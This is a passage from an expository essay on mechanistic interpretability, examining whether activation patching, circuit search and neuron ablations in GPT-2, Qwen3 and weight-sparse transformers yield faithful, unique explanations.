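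Chen and colleagues reject this interpretation because the model can do without any one edge in the path. Removing any one of the three left the whole model's accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31 per cent, which is worse than guessing. When the researchers banned all three edges, they could no longer find a good circuit for the whole task, though they could still find good circuits for each of two sentence patterns, which differ in the order of the names. Whether the model has a core for this task therefore depends on whether we count the two patterns as one task.

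How much circuits overlap also depends on how much of the model's behaviour they have to reproduce. With another search method, circuits that only had to score the right name above the wrong one overlapped by as little as 6 per cent. When they had to match the model's probabilities for every next token, the lowest overlap was 34 per cent. Part of the disagreement between circuits therefore comes from trying to explain very narrow behaviour.

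### Directions that work only when patched

Patching can also change the output through a direction that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The input affects the output only through the unit h₃. The unit h₁ varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The unit h₂ is dormant, meaning it is 0 for every input but would affect the output if it had any other value.

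To patch from input A into input B along a direction v of length one, we compute

new activations = h(B) + (p(A) − p(B)) v

where p is the value measured along v. Suppose the network is running on the input 1, and we patch in the value for the input 5 along the diagonal (0.71, 0.71, 0). The values along this diagonal are 0.71 and 3.54, so the activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, just as if the diagonal carried the input. But the patch worked by giving h₂ a value that it never has on any input.

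Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2, again with the names task. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name comes first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal. The MLP block of layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little. They used gradient descent to search this block for a direction that, when patched, would weaken the model's preference for the right name. They also searched the residual stream.

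| What the researchers patched | Decrease in the preference for the right name | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| A direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that the next weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, without the part that the next weights ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

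A decrease of 100 per cent means that the model no longer prefers either name. The direction in the MLP block had a much larger effect than the whole block, but it lost most of that effect without the part that the block's output weights map to zero. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect. Makelov and colleagues expect misleading directions to be common in MLP blocks, because this block's output weights map at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions of its neuron activations to zero.

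In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. Activations often vary along directions that later weights ignore, and they regard these results as discoveries about the network's geometry. They also argue that the check in the table would reject even h₃ in the small network. The direction of h₃ is (0, 0, 1), and removing the part that the output weights ignore leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching along the resulting direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

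The patching formula requires a direction of length one, but that calculation doesn't rescale the shortened direction. With rescaling, the output is 5 again. But the misleading diagonal also gives 5, because in a network with a single output, removing the ignored part always leaves the same direction. So Wu and colleagues are right that the check fails in the small network, though it fails because it accepts both directions. GPT-2's MLP block has 768 outputs, so the check can distinguish between directions there.

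Wu and colleagues also consider the search in the MLP block a failure, because the patch changed only 4.2 per cent of answers. But the patch still had a large effect. GPT-2 typically gives the right name odds of about 33 to 1. The preference in the table is the logarithm of these odds, so a decrease of 46.7 per cent would reduce them to roughly 6 to 1.

Patching the direction does control the network, as Wu and colleagues say. But the small network never reaches the state (3, 2, 1) by itself, so this doesn't show how it normally copies numbers. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the small network's hidden units would make the diagonal the direction it uses to copy numbers. In GPT-2, a similar change of axes would have to mix the MLP block with the residual stream, which the architecture keeps separate. Their case is therefore stronger for GPT-2 than for the small network.

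### When the mapping does the work

These patches all followed straight directions. With curved mappings, even a network that can't do a task can pass a patching test for it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves its result about unrestricted mappings under a few assumptions, mainly that the network solves the task, that each layer's activations still determine the input, and that for every possible output, each layer has activations that would produce it. Roughly, an unrestricted mapping can then identify the input from the activations, look up the algorithm's answer, and select activations that produce that answer. The researcher would credit the network with a computation that the mapping performs.

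The researchers also trained mappings for the names task. Flexible mappings reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In a model with 410 million parameters, linear mappings came close to 100 per cent only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own progress. The researchers find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify preferring linear mappings.

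The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that it works on new inputs. The flexible mapping failed on test sentences containing names that were not in the training sentences, probably because it had memorised its examples. Wu and colleagues make a similar criticism of a second experiment by Makelov and colleagues, which fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Testing on new inputs and on untrained networks therefore removes some false matches, but several explanations may still pass.

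### The Lion King neurons

Cammarata's essay for Goodfire describes an intervention on neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B. The model answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain, but after a group of 18 neurons is removed, it answers "Simba", the hero. The probability of "Scar" was 0.24 with these neurons removed, compared with 0.91 when 18 random neurons from the same layers were removed instead.

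This shows that the group affects the answer. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asks how much of such a group is necessary, whether other neurons would work as well, and whether the effect carries over to other questions. The study tested groups of 12 neurons in models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, not the neurons Goodfire studied. A group of 12 has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test every one.

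The main experiment used two-step questions. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz patched 12 neurons with their activations from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" Across three models from different families, such patches made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while patching random neurons never did.

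A few of the 12 neurons were often enough. For the Lion King question, the smallest sufficient subset had 4 neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 in Gemma-3-1B and 8 in Llama-3.2-1B. In 17 of the 28 cases, two sufficient subsets had no neuron in common.

Such alternatives can exist just because the model scores the final answer only slightly above the intermediate one. Call this difference in scores the margin, and suppose that each of the 12 neurons lowers it by 1. If the margin starts at 3.5, any four neurons reverse the preference, so the group contains three separate sufficient subsets. If it starts at 7.5, eight neurons are needed, and any two sets of eight must overlap. Each neuron has the same effect in both cases. Yavuz found separate subsets in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of 13 with a larger margin. This result is tentative because Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing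 some of the results.

Another experiment shows that a group of neurons can pass the usual tests without carrying information about the question. Yavuz had Qwen3-0.6B choose a country's capital from two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the correct answer's margin over the other option by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the same 12 neurons also reduced the margin on ten new questions. But when Yavuz replaced their activations with those from other capital questions, the margin hardly changed.

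This is because the activations were nearly the same for every question. Their typical size was 2.53, and they typically varied by only 0.12. The model needs these neurons to be active, but there is no sign that they carry information about France or Paris.

Comparing Goodfire's group with random neurons doesn't rule out a similar explanation. "Simba" may suggest that the model completed the first step of the riddle but not the second, but the small models often made this kind of mistake without any intervention. For example, they answered "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. General damage to two-step reasoning might therefore be enough to produce "Simba". A better comparison would replace the 18 activations with their values from an unrelated two-step riddle.

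When Yavuz ran this comparison on the smaller models' groups, the typical margin fell by 85 to 92 per cent. Much of the original effect could therefore come from disrupting the right answer. Patching the groups typically reduced the margin on other two-step questions by only 9 to 18 per cent, so the groups were not necessary for two-step reasoning in general.

The study is small. It uses at most 11 two-step questions per model and one random group per question, and it intervenes only at the last token. Its largest model has about a twentieth of the parameters of Qwen3-32B. The study shows which comparisons are still needed for Goodfire's example, but not what their results would be.

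### Networks with mostly zero weights

Researchers can also train networks that should be easier to test. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In one model, one neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes double marks from single ones, and an attention head uses this information to copy the right kind. Circuits for tasks like this were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

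Zero weights also restrict how a layer can be rotated. Rotation usually makes some of them non-zero, so the rotated network would exceed the limit on non-zero weights. The limit therefore biases training toward some axes over others.

The circuits may still be unfaithful to the network that contains them. To find a circuit, the researchers search for the smallest set of units that can do the task while all the other units stay at their average activations. As with flexible mappings, the search might assemble a new solution from the network's parts. For example, an attention head might attend to different words in the circuit than in the whole network. Gao and colleagues also showed that deleting the quotation circuit makes the model fail. This is evidence that the model needs those parts, but not that they play the same role in the whole network as in the circuit. One could test this by comparing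 their activations in both settings and checking whether the circuit makes the same mistakes as the network on unusual inputs.

### Which standards interventions can test

Intervening on a unit is the most direct test of whether a network uses it. If switching the unit's activation between values that occur on ordinary inputs changes the output in the expected way, the network depends on the unit. A lack of effect is weaker evidence that the network doesn't use the unit, because other units may do the same job.

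Interventions can also test describability if a description predicts an effect. If a neuron is described as making "John" more likely, increasing its activation should raise the probability of "John", but another description may predict the same effect.

A single rival explanation that passes the same tests refutes the claim that an explanation is unique. Confirming the claim is much harder, because researchers would have to rule out every rival, and they can list all the rivals only in very small networks.

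Testing for recurrence requires comparing more than one network. Someone could run every possible intervention on lamp network P without learning that other training runs end in Q.
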